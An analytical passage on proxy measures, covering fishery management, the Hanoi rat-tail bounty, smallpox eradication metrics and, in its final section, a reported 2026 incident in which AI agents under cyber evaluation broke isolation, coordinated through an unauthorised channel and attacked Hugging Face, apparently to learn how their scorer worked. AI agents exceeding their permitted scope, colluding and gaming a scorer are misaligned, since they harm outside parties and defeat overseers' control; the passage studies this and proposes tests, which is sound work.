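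Few managers have followed the example. Walters reported in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Models took years to build and used up the money for trials, officials were afraid to admit uncertainty, and the people who would lose income from a closure knew it. Active experiments also carry risks. By 1990, northern cod was so depleted that leaving some grounds open to fishing for comparison could have wiped out the stock.

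Some fisheries have adopted a less demanding version of robust decision making. Scientists choose a simple rule that sets the quota from the data, then simulate it under many models of the stock, including pessimistic ones. They keep the rule only if it performs tolerably under most of them. The International Whaling Commission's scientists developed such a procedure in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Like robust decision making, this approach does not protect against a fault that all the models share. For example, if every model had assumed that the fleet caught fish at random, the simulations would not have exposed the problem with the trawlers' catch rates.

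### Rat tails and cobras

Many people first hear of Goodhart's law through two colonial anecdotes. In one, the French administration in Hanoi pays for rat tails, so people cut the tails off live rats. In the other, the British in Delhi pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to collect the money and release them when the scheme ends.

The historian Michael Vann found records of Hanoi's campaign against rats in French colonial archives and published them in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). Rats had moved into the new sewers beneath the French quarter, and officials feared plague. In the spring of 1902 they hired men to hunt the rats underground, and the number killed in a day eventually exceeded 20,000. They also offered the public one cent for each rat tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, and health inspectors reported that people on the edge of the city were raising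 rats. The administration cancelled the bounty.

The records support the bounty and the fraud better than they support the usual moral. The reports of tailless rats and rat farms came from colonial officials, who had a low opinion of the people they were describing. Tails had stopped being a reliable sign of dead rats, but nobody counted the rats before or after, so it is unknown whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would otherwise have had. *Proxy failure*, a set of University of Bonn teaching slides by von Gaudecker and Stenhammar, uses the story to illustrate how an incentive can introduce a new action, cutting off tails, that raises the proxy without serving the goal. The story is a good example of this, but the slides cite only Wikipedia, so they show that the story is popular and add nothing to Vann's evidence.

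No comparable record is known for the Delhi cobras. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous in his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), and most later versions trace back to him or to one another. They seldom give a year, a sum of money or the name of an official. British authorities in India did pay rewards for dead snakes in the nineteenth century, so a scheme in Delhi is possible. Unless a document turns up, the anecdote is an illustration and should not count as a second case alongside Hanoi.

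### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox at first used a poor measure of progress, the number of vaccinations. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating the disease, and national programmes set out to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of their populations. India's vaccinators had recorded hundreds of millions of vaccinations by the mid-1960s, but outbreaks continued. Many of the vaccinations had gone to schoolchildren who were easy to reach and had already been vaccinated.

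A national average for vaccination can hide places where smallpox can still spread. Suppose each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 80 per cent of people are immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and an outbreak stops growing. But a country also reaches 80 per cent if nine-tenths of its people live in places with 89 per cent coverage and the rest live in places with none. In those unprotected places, each case still leads to five more.

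In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine to protect everyone. Missionaries told him by radio where people had smallpox, and he vaccinated those around them. Transmission in the region stopped within months, although fewer than half the people had been vaccinated. WHO's intensified programme, which began in 1967, came to rely on this method of finding and containing each outbreak. Staff now asked how many outbreaks remained and how quickly they could contain each one.

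When Indian smallpox teams began searching from house to house in 1973, they found thousands of cases that the routine reports had missed. Local officials had often concealed outbreaks because their superiors blamed them for every case. A minister who judged the eradication programme by its reported cases that autumn would have thought it was failing. Donald Henderson, who led the programme at WHO, and his colleagues encouraged staff to treat a newly discovered outbreak as useful information.

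The programme even offered the public a reward for reporting a case, which in India eventually rose to 1,000 rupees. A health worker visited every reported patient before anyone paid, and each genuine report directly gave the programme the chance it wanted to vaccinate the people nearby. These rewards therefore avoided the problem in Hanoi, where a rat tail did not show that there were fewer rats. Supervisors also revisited samples of villages to check that searchers had really been there.

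The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox cases were unusually useful to count because nearly everyone infected developed a visible rash, no animal carried the virus, and vaccination could still protect a person in the first few days after exposure. Polio, by contrast, infects many people without causing symptoms, so a programme that relies on visible cases will miss most infections.

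Changing the measure was one of several causes of the campaign's success. Mass vaccination had already removed the disease from many countries and reduced its spread elsewhere, and freeze-dried vaccine and a simpler needle made the work easier. The number of cases also left out some things people cared about, including the harm done by the campaign itself. The historian Paul Greenough has described how, in the last years of the campaign in South Asia, some teams entered homes at night and vaccinated people by force. Those methods helped bring the number of cases to zero.

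### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber-security skills, and they were supposed to be working in isolation. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

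METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. This resembles the reward hacking that researchers have measured on coding tasks, except that here a company outside the test bore the consequences. But investigators inferred the motive from what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can leave out some of what determined an action. It is also possible that the agents that began the attack were studying the scorer, while some that joined later were only copying the others.

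In an October 2026 article, which The Korea Times published as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that cheating, overconfidence and flattery should be expected because laboratories train models to raise imperfect scores such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark results. He quotes a log in which an agent acknowledged that an attack was out of scope, then gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". He also cites Anthropic, which attributed its own models' breaches of outside systems to recklessness in "the narrow pursuit of a task". Each round of training for a particular task changes the whole model, and Acemoglu suspects that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he grants that nobody can be sure.

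Leaders of the main laboratories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have called for the industry to pace its advances. In the version that Social Europe published, Acemoglu summarises their fear that AI is becoming very powerful while its aims diverge from those people set for it. He compares the AI they fear to a fast car that wants to take the wheel from its driver, whereas his own comparison is to a car with a good engine but faulty steering and brakes.

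The two readings overlap. Training on a poor score is one way for a system's aims to diverge from its developers', so a laboratory leader could accept Acemoglu's whole account of the cause. And a model too weak to break into anything would have harmed nobody, however badly its developers had chosen their metrics. The readings differ mainly in the remedy they imply. Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics and models confined to one field, such as legal work. If he is right, laboratories could keep building more capable systems once they had fixed the training. But if systems are becoming more capable than developers know how to control, better metrics would only delay the next incident.

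METR's finding on motive fits Acemoglu's reading somewhat better, because training on scores would be likely to produce agents preoccupied with a scorer. The finding is not conclusive, because a capable agent with almost any aim in a test could benefit from knowing how the scorer worked, and METR examined one incident with no comparison group. Neither reading emphasises two other circumstances mentioned in the log that Acemoglu quotes, an apparently impossible task and the example of other agents.

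Comparing successive models would not show which reading is right either. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more training on scored tasks, so a rise in misbehaviour fits both readings. Researchers would have to vary one factor at a time in a simulated network with no connection to real systems. They would also have to count attempts to leave the permitted area separately from successes, because a stronger model will succeed more often even if it tries no more often. The table gives the results that would favour each reading.

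| Comparison | Favours narrow metrics | Favours capability outrunning control |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable models, trained on narrow scores or on broader human review | Far fewer attempts after broader review | About as many attempts |
| Weaker and stronger models with the same kind of training | About as many attempts | More attempts by stronger models, or attempts that reviewers miss |
| Copies of one model, trained for one field or for many | Fewer attempts outside the task by the single-field copy | Little difference |

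The first comparison is the most informative but the hardest to arrange, because models trained in different ways seldom end up equally capable. Human review is also a proxy, and a model might learn to hide its attempts from reviewers, which would look like an improvement. Researchers would therefore need to check the models' actions with methods that weren't used to train them.

Some simpler tests could use the agents from the incident. If they attacked to find out how the scorer worked, telling them at the outset should remove most of the attempts. If they attacked because a task was impossible, there should be fewer attempts when every task has a solution. Cutting off the messages between agents would show how many acted only because others did. OpenAI is in the best position to run these tests, since it has the agents and the original evaluation, but outside investigators would need enough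 access to repeat them.
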